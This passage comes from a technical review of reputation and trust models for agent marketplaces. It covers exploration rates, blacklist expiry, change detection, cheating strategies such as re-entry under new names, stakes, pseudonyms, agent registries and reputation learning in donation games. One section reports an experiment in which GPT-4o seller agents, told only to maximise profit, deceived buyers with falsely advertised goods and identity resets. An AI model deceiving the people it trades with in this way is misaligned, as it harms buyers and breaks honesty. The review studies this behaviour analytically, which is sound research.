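The first term is the loss from the trials, and the second is the loss from waiting for the right trial. Their sum is smallest at p = √(n/T). With 32 sellers and 5,000 auctions, p is about 8%, close to the 10% in the example. Over 50,000 auctions, it falls to 2.5%.

Zhang proves that no method can improve on this worst-case loss by more than a constant factor. A buyer that spends very little on trials while nothing changes must risk a large loss if something changes. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* had already shown a version of this trade-off in 2008.

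According to that 2008 paper, any method whose loss grows only logarithmically with time T in an unchanging market can lose at least on the order of T/log T when payoffs change, which is almost proportional to T.

Noise increases the exploration needed. If the buyer in the 5,000-auction example needs seven purchases to notice an improvement, and makes all seven through random exploration, the best exploration rate rises from 8% to about 21%. The buyer can make fewer random purchases by following a surprisingly good trial with another purchase from the same seller.

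### Should a blacklist expire?

A buyer that permanently blacklists a seller gives it no more trials, so the buyer can never discover that the seller has improved. Whether to lift the ban depends on how much the buyer could lose in a trial and how long it would benefit from a good result.

Suppose the buyer's best current seller is worth 80 per purchase, and a banned seller would be worth 90 if it had improved. If it hasn't, the trial could cost the buyer 126, as in Tran and Cohen's market. With N purchases still to make, including the trial, lifting the ban pays if the chance of improvement is greater than

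$$\frac{126}{126 + 10N}.$$

That chance must be above 56% for a buyer with 10 purchases left, above 20% with 50 left, and above 2.5% with 500 left. If the buyer already has a seller worth 90, lifting the ban gains nothing. Bans should therefore expire in long-lasting markets with few good sellers, and can be permanent where good sellers are plentiful. The buyer can also reduce the risk by making the trial order small.

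The buyer must then choose a new rating for the returning seller. A seller that delivers a value of 90 needs 51 purchases to become reputable if it starts at -0.85, just above the blacklist threshold (L) of -0.9, but 13 if it starts at 0. From either rating, one delivery of the worst kind puts it back on the blacklist. The lower start protects the buyer better only against small shortfalls, which could total about 26 before a new ban, compared with 147 from a rating of 0. Starting at 0 therefore seems better for most buyers, perhaps with a longer ban after each relapse.

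### Learning how much to forget

A buyer rarely knows in advance how quickly a seller will change. Wang and colleagues use the seller's record to set how much the buyer forgets, treating the buyer's own history as if it were an advisor. The buyer uses this history to predict the share of good deliveries in the next batch of trades, then scores the prediction's accuracy as 1 minus its typical error, giving more weight to predictions and results that rest on more evidence. The history's average accuracy becomes the weight of the old trades in the next estimate.

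For example, suppose 40 of a seller's first 50 deliveries are good but only 25 of the next 50. The typical error is about 0.31, so the accuracy is 0.69. If the seller keeps surprising the buyer this much, old trades end up with about 69% of their original weight after each batch. (The published pseudocode credits the history with its error instead of its accuracy, which contradicts the explanation in the text and would reward bad predictions.)

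Wang and colleagues tested the method on six simulated types of seller, with 50 transactions in each period. For a seller that performed well 90% of the time, the method beat every fixed forgetting factor. But a well-chosen fixed factor with rapid forgetting predicted better for sellers that turned bad halfway through or whose quality drifted. One likely reason is that the history's accuracy score never discounts old results, so after 50 stable periods, one failed prediction can lower it by only about 2 percentage points.

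No method worked for a seller that alternated between two good periods and two bad ones. All had errors close to 0.50, the error a buyer would get by always predicting 0.5. The method did at least give a low certainty, which a buyer could take as a reason to stay away. A buyer that knew the cycle could do much better by keeping a separate rating for each phase, such as one for lunch and one for dinner, though each rating would be based on fewer trades.

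They also predicted 1,034 ratings of five Amazon sellers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.34, compared with 0.35 for the best fixed factor. Both errors amount to about 1.4 stars on a five-star scale. The difference is tiny, but the method has a practical advantage because nobody had to find the best fixed factor first.

### Detecting a change

Another approach is to keep a long memory but erase it when the seller seems to have changed. Suppose a seller normally fails on 5% of deliveries. The buyer checks deliveries in blocks of ten and erases its memory after any block with three or more failures. If the failure rate jumps to 50%, the next full block triggers an erasure 95% of the time. If the rate stays at 5%, a false alarm occurs about once in 870 purchases. But if the rate only doubles to 10%, the buyer takes about 140 purchases on average to notice.

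*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) divides the loss from such methods into the loss from forced exploration, the loss before the learner detects a change, and the ordinary loss from learning again afterwards. False alarms and late detections add to this, so the guarantee depends on both being unlikely. Such guarantees typically assume that every change is large enough to detect, according to *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026), but this may never be true of a seller that gets worse slowly.

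Even a buyer that wants only a satisfactory seller, not the best one, can lose out when sellers change. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, such a learner's loss grows at least in proportion to the number of changes multiplied by a factor that rises slowly with the time between them. Tran and Cohen's demanded value (d) therefore doesn't remove the need to keep testing sellers.

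### Sellers that judge themselves

A seller often learns that its quality has changed long before its buyers do. Lygizou and Kalles (2025), in *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, use this by having providers decide whether they are fit for a task. The inspiration is the way connections between brain cells strengthen and weaken. A buyer sends its request to every provider nearby, first asking for perfect quality and then lowering its demands until one accepts. Each provider keeps a weight w between 0 and 1 for each buyer and task, starting at 0.5 if it has no relevant experience, and accepts only if w is at least 0.5. The buyer's feedback changes the weight:

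$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(1-w) \quad\text{or}\quad w \leftarrow w - 0.1\,(1-w),$$

depending on whether the provider succeeded.

The 2025 version adds a quick check for sudden drops in performance, which is scored from -10 to 10. A provider that scored 0 or less on its latest job labels itself bad. Until a later job goes better, it refuses any task that requires a performance of at least 0.

This check uses only the latest trade, so it reacts very quickly but is sensitive to noise. An ordinary provider with an average performance of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2 has about an 11% chance of labeling itself bad after any job. It can then clear that label only on a low-quality request, which may never come if better providers are nearby.

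Lygizou and Kalles ran 14 experiments with 100 providers and 500 buyers. They compared the new version with their previous one and with FIRE, an established model in which buyers choose providers using their own experience and other agents' reports. FIRE keeps a buyer's last ten ratings of a provider and gives recent ones more weight.

| Change in each round | Result for the new version against FIRE |
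|---|---|
| None | Better, except on the first interaction |
| 10% chance that a provider's average shifts by up to 1 | Better early on, slightly worse later |
| 2% chance that a provider switches type | Better, except on the first interaction |
| Up to 10% of providers replaced | Better overall |
| Up to 30% of providers replaced | Worse |
| Up to 10% of buyers replaced | Better throughout |
| Several kinds of change at once, with up to 2% of providers replaced | Better throughout |

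When providers switched type, the new version also scored about 2 points higher than the old one on average. The new version did worse than FIRE under heavy turnover because new providers had to learn their own abilities by failing.

The method avoids the 320-auction wait because a provider that gets worse can withdraw before another buyer has to find out. But the experiments assume honest providers. In Tran's market, where buyers pay first, a self-interested seller would lose money by refusing an order it expected to fulfill badly. Lygizou and Kalles acknowledge this and suggest adding penalties or fees, which they did not test. Their results therefore show how useful self-knowledge is among cooperative agents, but not whether competing sellers would use it honestly.

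### When a learned rating stays informative

A rating is useful if it predicts a seller's next delivery better than the market average does. For sudden switches, the limit can be worked out exactly. Let s be the probability that a seller's quality has stayed the same since the buyer's last purchase, and suppose that a seller that changes gets a new quality drawn at random from the market. Let R be the variance of the noise in single outcomes divided by the variance in average quality between sellers. After many purchases, an estimate with a constant learning rate beats the market average if

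$$R < \frac{3s - 1 - \alpha s}{1 - s + \alpha s}.$$

| Average purchases between changes | Highest R with α = 0.1 | Highest R with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 19 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 15.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The slower rate, α = 0.1, is less affected by noise but isn't always more accurate. If sellers change every ten purchases on average, it gives a smaller error than α = 0.5 only when R is above about 1.1.

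The value of s depends on how often the buyer trades with the seller. If a seller changes with probability h in each auction and the buyer returns every m auctions, then s = (1 - h)ᵐ. Suppose sellers change once in 300 auctions on average, and α is 0.1. For a regular supplier that the buyer uses every ten auctions, the rating is informative for any R up to about 14. For a seller that the buyer tries once in 320 auctions, the rating does worse than the market average even without noise. As a rule of thumb, the buyer must return at least about as often as the seller changes. A weaker record can still be somewhat useful if the buyer blends it with the market average.

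When sellers change slowly and the learning rate α is optimal, the rating's error variance just after a purchase is α times the noise variance. The rating is informative as long as this variance, plus the variance that drift adds before the next purchase, is smaller than the variance between sellers.

When sellers turn over quickly, a new one may leave before it can earn a reputation. At one exploratory purchase per 320 auctions, a seller that stays for 1,000 auctions gets about three, but a new seller that delivers a value of 90 in Tran and Cohen's market needs 13 to become reputable. Raising exploration to 30%, the most that Tran suggests, increases the number to about nine, which is still too few. A buyer in such a market has to lower its reputable threshold (H), concentrate its trials on fewer newcomers or rely on other buyers' reports.

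## Sellers that exploit the score

A strategic seller works out which sequence of good and bad deliveries earns the most under the buyer's rule. The sellers in the previous section also changed in quality, but those changes didn't depend on how buyers scored them.

### What a score takes for granted

*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) describes several ways to exploit a score. Each works because the scoring rule relies on an assumption about sellers that may be false.

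Many rules treat all trades as equally informative. Suppose a seller honestly delivers 50 items at $2 each, which gives it a beta score of 0.98. It then takes $500 for a laptop and ships nothing. Its score falls only to 0.96, since the formula counts one failure in 51 sales. If the formula counted dollars instead of sales, the score would fall to 0.17.

A seller can repeatedly cheat a buyer that forgets old failures. Suppose a buyer remembers a seller's last ten deliveries, placing small orders if at least 90% were good and large orders only if all of them were. The seller can cheat on a large order, deliver ten small ones honestly until the buyer has forgotten, and cheat again. A buyer with a complete record would never place another large order after being cheated. Salehi-Abari and White prove that a cheating seller can find a cycle of this kind that works forever against four types of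 trust model, including FIRE and Yu and Singh's rule. It can't do so against their own model, which uses growing penalties.

Buyers also tend to treat a score as up to date, which lets a seller keep cheating until its first bad ratings appear.

Reputation deters a seller from cheating only if the seller will need it later, so a seller that plans to leave can cheat freely. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* found signs of this on eBay, where negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left.

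Finally, a score is attached to a name, and one seller may use several names. A cheating seller can abandon a name with a bad score and re-enter under a new one. Tran's ceiling of 720 on what a buyer can lose to one seller then applies to each name rather than to the seller as a whole. Buyers that don't share their experience are especially exposed.

### The known last trade

A seller's exit from the market can cause problems long before it happens. Suppose a buyer and a seller both know that they can trade exactly ten times. As in the earlier example, an honest sale earns the seller 5 and a dishonest one earns it 45.

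The seller would cheat on the tenth sale because it has no later orders to lose. The buyer expects this and refuses the tenth trade, however well the first nine went. That makes the ninth trade effectively the last, so the seller has no reason to be honest in it and the buyer refuses it too. The same reasoning rules out every earlier trade. The two never trade, although ten honest sales would have earned the seller 50.

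One reply is that traders rarely know which trade is their last. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, note that a random chance of leaving acts much like a discount factor. If each trade has a 90% chance of leading to another, the pair still trades ten times on average, but any trade may be followed by another. That chance is just above the 8/9 that honesty requires in this example, so the seller stays honest. But the seller itself must be uncertain. If it knows its closing date and the buyer doesn't, trade continues normally until the seller cheats at the end.

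Another reply is that a departing seller may be able to sell its name. If cheating would make the name worthless, the seller does better to deliver honestly on its last sale if it can sell the name for more than 40. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.95, an honest successor that could earn nothing without the name would pay up to 100 for it. A cheat would pay up to 45, the profit from using it once. If γ is below 8/9, the cheat can outbid the honest successor and then cheat customers who don't know the name has changed hands. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Tadelis in which names pass from more skilled sellers to less skilled ones. This makes reputations less informative, but not worthless.

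The argument also assumes the buyer is certain that the seller is selfish. If the buyer thinks the seller might be honest by nature, a selfish seller can gain by acting honestly until close to the end.

### Attacks on five published models

Kerr and Cohen programmed sellers to use these strategies and tested them against five trust models. Cohen had helped develop two of the models, Tran and Cohen's buyer and Basic Trunits. In Basic Trunits, the market operator gives each new seller some trust units. The seller must put up units in proportion to the value of each sale. It loses them if it cheats and earns more if it delivers.

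The simulated market had 100 buyers and three groups of 250 sellers: honest ones, cheats that failed to deliver half the time at random, and strategic cheats. Feedback took 14 days. To favour the trust models, Kerr and Cohen had buyers always report truthfully and share their reports with everyone in the models that used reports. The table shows the average cheat's profit as a percentage of an honest seller's over the last 500 of 1,000 simulated days.

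| Trust model | Random cheating | Cheating during the lag | Re-entry | Small sales, then large | Several attacks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 139% | 5,573% | 146% | 6,765% |
| Beta reputation | 63% | 59% | 229% | 126% | 288% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 74% | 310% | 225% | 613% |
| Yu and Singh (a later model) | 82% | 270% | 263% | 200% | 723% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 101% | 292% | 35% | 578% |

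Random cheating, which designers of trust models usually test against, earned sellers less than honesty under every model except Tran and Cohen's. Sellers that planned their cheating did far better, even though Kerr and Cohen chose the timing arbitrarily. In the lag attack, for example, a seller was honest for 45 days, cheated for 15 and then opened a new account.

The last column is perhaps the most worrying, because each cheat ran several attacks at once through separate accounts and so didn't need to know which trust model the buyers used. It lost almost nothing when an attack failed, since buyers just ignored that account.

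The advantage of cheating depends on honest sellers' profit margin, however. An honest seller kept 25% of the price after costs, while a cheat kept all of it, so a cheat needed a quarter of an honest seller's sales to earn as much. Under the beta system, re-entering cheats sold 57% as much as honest sellers. With the same sales, they would have earned less than honest sellers if honest sellers had kept more than 57% of the price.

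Tran and Cohen's buyers would have lost money at any profit margin, because re-entering cheats sold them about 14 times as much as honest sellers did. The cheats sold so much partly because the market did not limit listings. An honest seller offered only the products it could supply, which was ten at most, while a re-entering cheat advertised all 1,000. A product therefore had one or two honest offers on average and as many as 250 false ones. Buyers rarely came across an honest seller, and what they learned about a cheat was useless once it had abandoned the account.

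Kerr and Cohen acknowledge that Tran and Cohen's model wasn't designed for a market with so many products and so much turnover. A listing fee would probably have reduced the damage considerably, so the 5,573% figure is as much a result of free advertising as of the rating rule.

They also found that a seller could profit from multiple accounts without cheating anyone. If the buyer can't tell the offers apart, a seller that offers a product through nine accounts, against one rival with a single account, has a 90% chance of winning the sale. Sellers that did this earned three to five times as much as ordinary honest sellers under all five models.

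### Language-model sellers and staked guarantees

Kerr and Cohen wrote their cheats' strategies by hand. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would adopt similar strategies without being told to cheat. In their simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds. The sellers' prompt made profit their only objective. Prices were fixed, and buyers found out a good's quality only after paying.

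| Good made and claim | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, sold as high | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, sold as low | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, sold as high | $6 | -$4 |

Buyers rated each purchase with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which became public after a delay. In some markets, sellers could also back a claim with money, a guarantee that Lei and colleagues call a warrant. To guarantee high quality, a seller put up $8. A buyer that received low quality could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the $8. The seller then lost $2 on the sale instead of making $6. Falsely guaranteeing high quality is less profitable than honestly selling it if buyers challenge more than a quarter of the false claims.

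To measure intent, Lei and colleagues interviewed every seller in every round of the market without guarantees, and kept the interviews out of the sellers' memory. In one question, they asked whether the seller would switch to low quality to maximise profit or remain honest if this were the final round and its reputation would be deleted afterwards. Every seller chose low quality every time. In answer to other questions, sellers chose to reset a damaged identity 63% of the time, to exploit buyers at the start of the market 43% of the time, and to cheat while ratings were delayed 16% of the time.

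These answers don't record what the sellers did. The exit question was hypothetical and didn't cover whether the seller would advertise the low-quality good as high quality. In the question about identity, sellers were told that they had many bad reviews because of past fraud, whether or not this was true.

Actual cheating was much less common. In the market where the interviews took place, 26% of the units that sellers listed were low-quality goods advertised as high quality, and sellers reset their identities about 11 times per run. In the ratings-only market that Lei and colleagues compared with guarantees, false listings made up 13% of the total. The table gives averages over five runs of each market in that comparison.

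| | Ratings only | Ratings and guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 357 | 462 |
| Genuine high-quality units | 216 | 365 |
| Low-quality units sold as high | 46 | 14 |
| Total seller profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Total buyer gain | $776 | $1,485 |

With guarantees, deception fell sharply, to 3% of sales, and both buyers and sellers did better. Fewer false claims account for only about 18% of the buyers' extra gain. The rest came from sellers making more high-quality goods. In the ratings-only market, sellers had left more than a third of their production budgets unspent.

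It's also unclear whether the threat of losing a stake caused the fall in deception. The profits and gains in the table are exactly what they would be if no seller had lost a stake. Buyers bought every unit on offer, guaranteed or not, so a seller could make a false claim without a guarantee and risk nothing. Lei and colleagues point out that a rational seller would do just that. The models may have become more honest because the rules in their prompts now mentioned honest advertising, rather than because cheating had become unprofitable.

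Ratings had no financial effect in this market either, since they changed neither sales nor prices. A seller that cared only about profit should therefore have cheated from the first round, earning $54 a round from nine false units instead of $16 from four honest high-quality ones. The sellers averaged about $12. Because cheating was more profitable from the start, the experiment can't show whether reputation keeps a seller honest until its last trade. The sellers may have planned for the end, however, since their reasoning behind false listings turned more openly to deception in rounds 8 to 10.

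Lei and colleagues also posted messages that the sellers could read about higher fees, a price war or urgent debts. With guarantees, false sales fell to zero under the fee message and to one per run under the debt message, but only from 10 to 8 per run under the price-war message.

All the agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024 that is far behind the leading models of late 2026. A more capable seller might notice that unguaranteed lies carried no risk, or better training might make it more honest. The rates for GPT-4o are little evidence of which is more likely. Guarantees have some support from outside this market. Lei and colleagues took the design from an experiment with language-model sellers and human buyers, where it also reduced cheating.

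### Why newcomers have to pay

A stake works within a single sale, so it can deter even a seller that is about to disappear. Without stakes, a market has to discourage sellers from starting over under a new identity. Friedman and Resnick worked out what the market loses by doing this.

In one model, the market pairs traders at random in every period. If both cooperate, each gains 1. A trader that cheats a cooperative partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the history of every name, but traders can take a new name for free.

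If traders couldn't change names, they could punish anyone who had cheated in the previous period and trust everyone else, including newcomers. When new names are free, a cheater would return as a newcomer to escape punishment, so newcomers have to do worse than established traders. In what Friedman and Resnick call paying dues, an established trader sometimes cheats a newcomer, who has to accept it.

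Suppose that 10% of traders leave in each period and newcomers replace them. Cheating a partner brings an extra gain of 1 now. Let q be the probability that an established trader cheats a newcomer. A cheat that returns under a new name has a 90% chance of meeting an established trader, which then costs it 2 with probability q. It also gives up a 10% chance of meeting a newcomer and collecting 1 with probability q. Since the cheat has only a 90% chance of still being in the market, the dues deter it if

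$$0.9\,(0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1)\,q \ge 1,$$

or if q is at least about 0.58. Honest newcomers pay as well, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

Some of what newcomers lose goes to established traders, so the market as a whole loses less than newcomers do. If a share x of traders leaves in each period, the loss is x/(2 - x) of the gains from full cooperation, or about 5% in this example. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large market with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement can do significantly better. Punishing newcomers only after somebody has cheated doesn't help, because somebody has almost always cheated in a large market.

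Tran and Cohen's buyer gives each new seller a rating of 0, so any seller with a negative rating gains by changing its name. The buyer could instead start newcomers just above the blacklist threshold (L), but honest ones would then need about four times as many good deliveries to become reputable. Exploration can make the problem worse, because a buyer that gives unfamiliar sellers a bonus, as Teacy and colleagues' agent does, gives the same cheat a new bonus each time it registers under a new name.

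An entry fee can replace dues, so that traders can trust newcomers immediately. But a fee that deters rich cheats may exclude poor honest traders. In Friedman and Resnick's example, rich traders care about money only 1% as much as poor ones do. If 10% of traders leave each period, the fee must be at least 111 to deter a rich cheat, but a poor trader expects to gain only 10 from its entire time in the market.

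Their preferred solution is to allow each person one pseudonym per market, which can't be replaced. An intermediary checks who the person is and certifies the pseudonym with a blind signature, a cryptographic method that lets the intermediary sign the pseudonym without seeing it. Other traders then know that the person can't start again under a new pseudonym, but not who the person is. For software agents, the limit would have to apply to the owner, since one owner can run thousands of agents.

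### Cheating and starting again

In the model by Gatta and colleagues, a better reputation brings an agent more business, which it can either serve or steal from. An agent that cheats can also start again with a new identity.

In their main numerical example, the agent earns a fee of 6% on its business and could steal 70% of it. Restarting costs 0.05, where 1 is the most business an agent can have, and a new identity brings in only 0.01. Reputations change very slowly. With a discount factor of 0.9, their formulas give these long-run values:

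| Business handled | Staying honest | Cheating and restarting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Sellers with less than about 0.45 of the maximum business stay honest, while larger ones cheat because they gain more by cheating but lose no more by restarting. A buyer that always chooses the seller with the best reputation would therefore choose one that is about to cheat. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying honest would be worth 1.20 to the largest seller, and sellers of every size would stay honest.

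A stake can also deter cheating. Suppose an agent has to put up 10% of the business it handles and loses this if it cheats. If tying up the money costs 3% of the stake per period, honesty is worth 0.57 to the largest agent and cheating about 0.56, so the agent stays honest. The stake also lowers honest agents' income. Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger stake gives honest agents less reason to invest in quality, so the stake should be no larger than needed to deter cheating.

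They also found that cheating was generally profitable in more situations when the agent could keep its old identity and part of its record than when it had to restart with a new one. A market therefore needs to ensure that a serious theft ruins the old name, even if a new one is easy to get. The model uses no data from real markets and assumes that feedback always matches quality exactly, so the cutoff of 0.45 is only an illustration.

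### What an agent registry records

Some developers are already building public reputation records for software agents. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. The draft, published in August 2025, has three registries.

The identity registry gives each agent a token that points to a description of its services and records the blockchain address that controls it. The reputation registry lets clients attach public feedback to the agent. The third registry records checks by independent validators, which might rerun a job or verify a cryptographic proof that the agent did it correctly.

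The standard doesn't fix a formula for turning feedback into a score, so two markets can rate the same agent differently. It also doesn't establish who is behind an agent (Gatta and colleagues write that the registry provides a protocol identity but not an economic one), so an owner can abandon a token with bad feedback and register another.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* makes identity tokens transferable, so the owner of a retiring agent can sell its reputation. This gives the owner a reason to keep the agent honest until the end. But the buyer may be a cheat who wants the good record to commit a single large theft. The service can also change without a sale. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, one developer worried that an agent's signature doesn't cover the language model it runs on. If so, an owner could replace a good model with a cheaper one and keep the old feedback.

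The standard doesn't cover payments either, although feedback can include proof of payment. Such proof makes fake reviews more expensive, but an owner can still pay its own agent from another account and get most of the money back. The validation registry could provide stronger evidence, at least for work that others can check. Circle, which issues digital dollars, describes this kind of validation as still "emerging" and a trusted ranking of agents based on several kinds of evidence as "missing".

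## When every agent is learning

Most of the experiments so far held one side of the market fixed while the other side learned. When a whole population learns at once, each agent has to respond to public reputations while the other agents' responses, and what the reputations mean, are still changing. Two agents may also never meet again. If they don't, the victim of a cheat can't retaliate, and the cheat loses only if later partners know what it did and act on it.

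### The donation game

Researchers usually study this problem with the donation game, which Geng and colleagues also used. In this game, a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. If b = 5 and c = 1, two agents that help each other once each gain 4, but an agent that accepts help and gives none gains 5. After each decision, an assessment rule updates the donor's reputation. The table shows three well-known rules.

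| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

Under image scoring, helping always counts as good and refusing always counts as bad, so agents lose reputation even for refusing to help cheats. Suppose everyone else helps only partners with a good reputation. A donor that refuses a known cheat saves 1, but its own reputation turns bad and its next partner withholds help worth 5, so it does better to help the cheat. If every agent reasons this way, cheats receive as much help as anyone else, and agents lose nothing by having a bad reputation. Geng and colleagues' agents did not have to learn to refuse cheats, which is half of the strategy.

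Simple standing and stern judging both let a donor refuse to help a recipient with a bad reputation without losing its own good one. They differ only in how they judge a donor that helps such a recipient. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, count both among the "leading eight", a set of rules that earlier theorists found could keep cooperation stable, meaning that a population already following the rule resists newcomers that behave differently. Agents that start without any rule may still never learn one of these.

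### Two things to agree on

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether they would. Learners in this game have to coordinate both on how to act on reputations and on which assessment rule to use when assigning them.

Even if a platform imposes stern judging, the labels "good" and "bad" mean nothing to a new learner, which sees only a 1 or a 0. If every agent helps partners labeled 0 and refuses those labeled 1, stern judging labels them all 0 and everyone cooperates. But if half the agents adopt this convention and half adopt the opposite one, the members of each group keep earning the label that only their own group helps. With ten agents, four of an agent's nine possible partners belong to its own group, so cooperation falls to about 44%.

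In the first experiment, a central observer applied stern judging, and ten Q-learning agents only had to learn how to act. Both partners in an encounter decided whether to help. The agents had a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, explored 10% of the time, and trained for 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters each. At b = 5, they cooperated barely more than under a rule that gave everyone a bad reputation. At b = 10, cooperation reached about 40%. Earlier models, in which agents copy successful agents instead of learning from their own rewards, had predicted about 70% cooperation at b = 5.

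The mechanism failed because universal refusal also sustains itself. If nobody rewards a good reputation, an agent that helps pays 1 and gets nothing back. Much as in Geng and colleagues' study, helping a good partner under stern judging is worthwhile only if

$$\gamma\, b\, d > c,$$

where d is how much more likely a random partner is to help an agent with a good reputation than one with a bad reputation. At b = 5, that difference must be about 20 percentage points, and at b = 10 about 10 points. Early in training, agents act almost haphazardly, so the difference is close to zero. They learn to refuse, and by then no one is left to reward the few that experiment with helping.

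A learner must also consider its own reputation. Otherwise, helping and refusing appear to lead to the same next situation, and refusing always looks better by 1. Anastassacos and colleagues describe the learner's situation as only the partner's reputation, although the strategies they analyse depend on both agents' reputations. Their later experiments succeeded, which suggests that the program included both.

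### Fixed agents and imagined partners

Anastassacos and colleagues then added "seeded" agents, which don't learn. They always help partners with a good reputation and refuse the rest. With two seeded agents out of ten, the other eight reliably learned to cooperate and adopted the same strategy. The seeded agents didn't have this effect under the rule that gave everyone a bad reputation.

The inequality above explains why two seeded agents are enough but one is not. Each is one of a learner's nine possible partners, so it adds 11 percentage points to d, which must reach 20. In a large population, the required share is about c/b, which is why the experiments needed about 20% at every population size. If the benefit of helping were only twice its cost, half the population would have to be seeded agents.

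The other remedy was an internal reward, which the researchers call introspection. An agent's reward becomes

$$\alpha U + (1-\alpha)\,S,$$

where U is its real payoff and S is what it would earn by playing against a copy of itself. (Here α is a weight, not the learning rate.) This raised cooperation to at most 75%, because it made agents more willing to help without settling which label deserved help. Combining it with just 5% seeded agents gave at least 90%.

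Both remedies did worse when agents also had to learn how to judge. After each encounter, a randomly chosen third agent assigned the reputations and got no reward for doing it well. Without either remedy, the population stopped cooperating. When half the agents were seeded, cooperation among the learners reached only 30%. Adding the internal reward raised it to 80%, and in about 75% of cases the agents settled on image scoring, which is surprising given that rule's flaw. A likely reason is that the seeded agents kept refusing agents with a bad reputation even when this damaged their own reputations, which no self-interested learner would do.

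### LR2: learning to judge

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did without seeded agents. Their method, LR2 (Learning with Reputation Reward), gives each agent one policy for choosing whether to cooperate and another for rating its neighbours from 0 to 1. An agent's public reputation P is a running average of its neighbours' ratings, and it changes the agent's reward:

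$$\text{reward} = \big[\beta + (1-\beta)P\big] \times \text{payoff}.$$

With β = 0.6, an agent with a perfect reputation receives its full payoff as reward, while one with a reputation of zero receives 60% of it. At β = 1, reputation has no effect on the reward.

The rating policy learns from the difference between each neighbour's contribution to the agent's payoff and the average neighbour's contribution. As printed, the formula adds up these differences over all neighbours, which always gives zero, so the program presumably uses them separately. The policy also incurs a small penalty for disagreeing with other agents' ratings. Moderate pressure to agree worked best. Under the strongest temptation to defect, cooperation was lowest when agreement had as much weight as payoff.

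Ren and colleagues placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played with its four neighbours. The games are equivalent to donation games in which an agent gives up 0.1 so that its neighbour gains 1.1, or gives up 0.3 so that its neighbour gains 1.3.

| Agents | Cooperation at cost 0.1 | Cooperation at cost 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| See only neighbours' past actions | 0% | 0% |
| Also see reputations, with no effect on reward | 95% | 0% |
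| LR2 | 100% | 98% |

Seeing reputations was therefore enough in the mild dilemma, but the harder one required a change in the reward.

The evidence that agents benefit from learning their own ratings is weaker. In a slightly harder game, LR2 reached 82% cooperation and image scoring 80%. When the temptation was greater still, LR2 fell to 15% and image scoring to 11%, but simple standing achieved 37%. These results only partly support Ren and colleagues' conclusion that ready-made rules generally do worse than LR2.

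LR2 was also fragile. Cooperation fell from 82% to 35% if 10% of agents ignored the reputation part of their reward, and disappeared if 30% did. With eight neighbours instead of four, cooperation fell to 1%. Agents did not need fixed neighbours to cooperate. They cooperated at least 98% of the time when they met one or four random partners per round, but never when they met eight.

### Reputation from game rewards alone

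In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticise LR2 for multiplying an agent's losses, as well as its gains, by its reputation. An agent that helps a cheat is penalised for the full loss if its reputation is good, but for only part of it if its reputation is bad. Early in training, when many attempts at cooperation fail, this discourages the agents with the best reputations from trying again.

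The paper's own method, COOPER, leaves the reward unchanged. Each agent keeps a rating between -1 and 1 for every other agent. Before a game, one module combines the agent's ratings with those of its neighbours in a communication network. After the game, another module updates the partner's rating from their last two encounters. The agent trains both modules and its choice of action together, so it learns to rate others in whatever way increases its own game rewards.

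Ten such agents played a donation game in which the helper gives up c = 0.3 and the recipient gains b = 0.5, only 1.7 times as much. On a network with a few well-connected hubs, they cooperated 73% of the time. Cooperation failed entirely without the module that learns from direct encounters, and fell noticeably without gossip. An agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to defect.

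COOPER could also change how other agents behaved. In one test, a single COOPER agent joined agents that refused to help anyone whose reputation was 0.5 or lower. It kept helping until its reputation passed that level and the others began to help it in return. It then rated them highly, and its neighbours spread those ratings until the others started helping one another too.

The results depend heavily on scale and starting conditions. With the same amount of training, cooperation fell to 40% among 30 agents and 34% among 60. Among ten agents, it fell to 38% if all ratings started at 1 instead of 0, and to 47% if agents could misrepresent their ratings.

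The ratings that emerged may not be what a user would call a reputation. In a fully connected network, an agent learned to lower its rating of a partner after helping it and to raise the rating after refusing. Two agents following this rule cooperate by alternating between helping each other and both refusing. Song and colleagues argue that neither can gain by departing from the pattern. In their example, B refuses when it should help and gains 0.5, then helps when A refuses and loses 0.3, for the same total of 0.2 as before. But the simplified rule in their analysis would not protect A if B cheated by refusing both times. Under that rule, A's rating of B depends only on A's own actions, so A would go on helping in every other encounter, and B would earn 0.5 every two encounters instead of 0.2.

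### One learner in a fixed population

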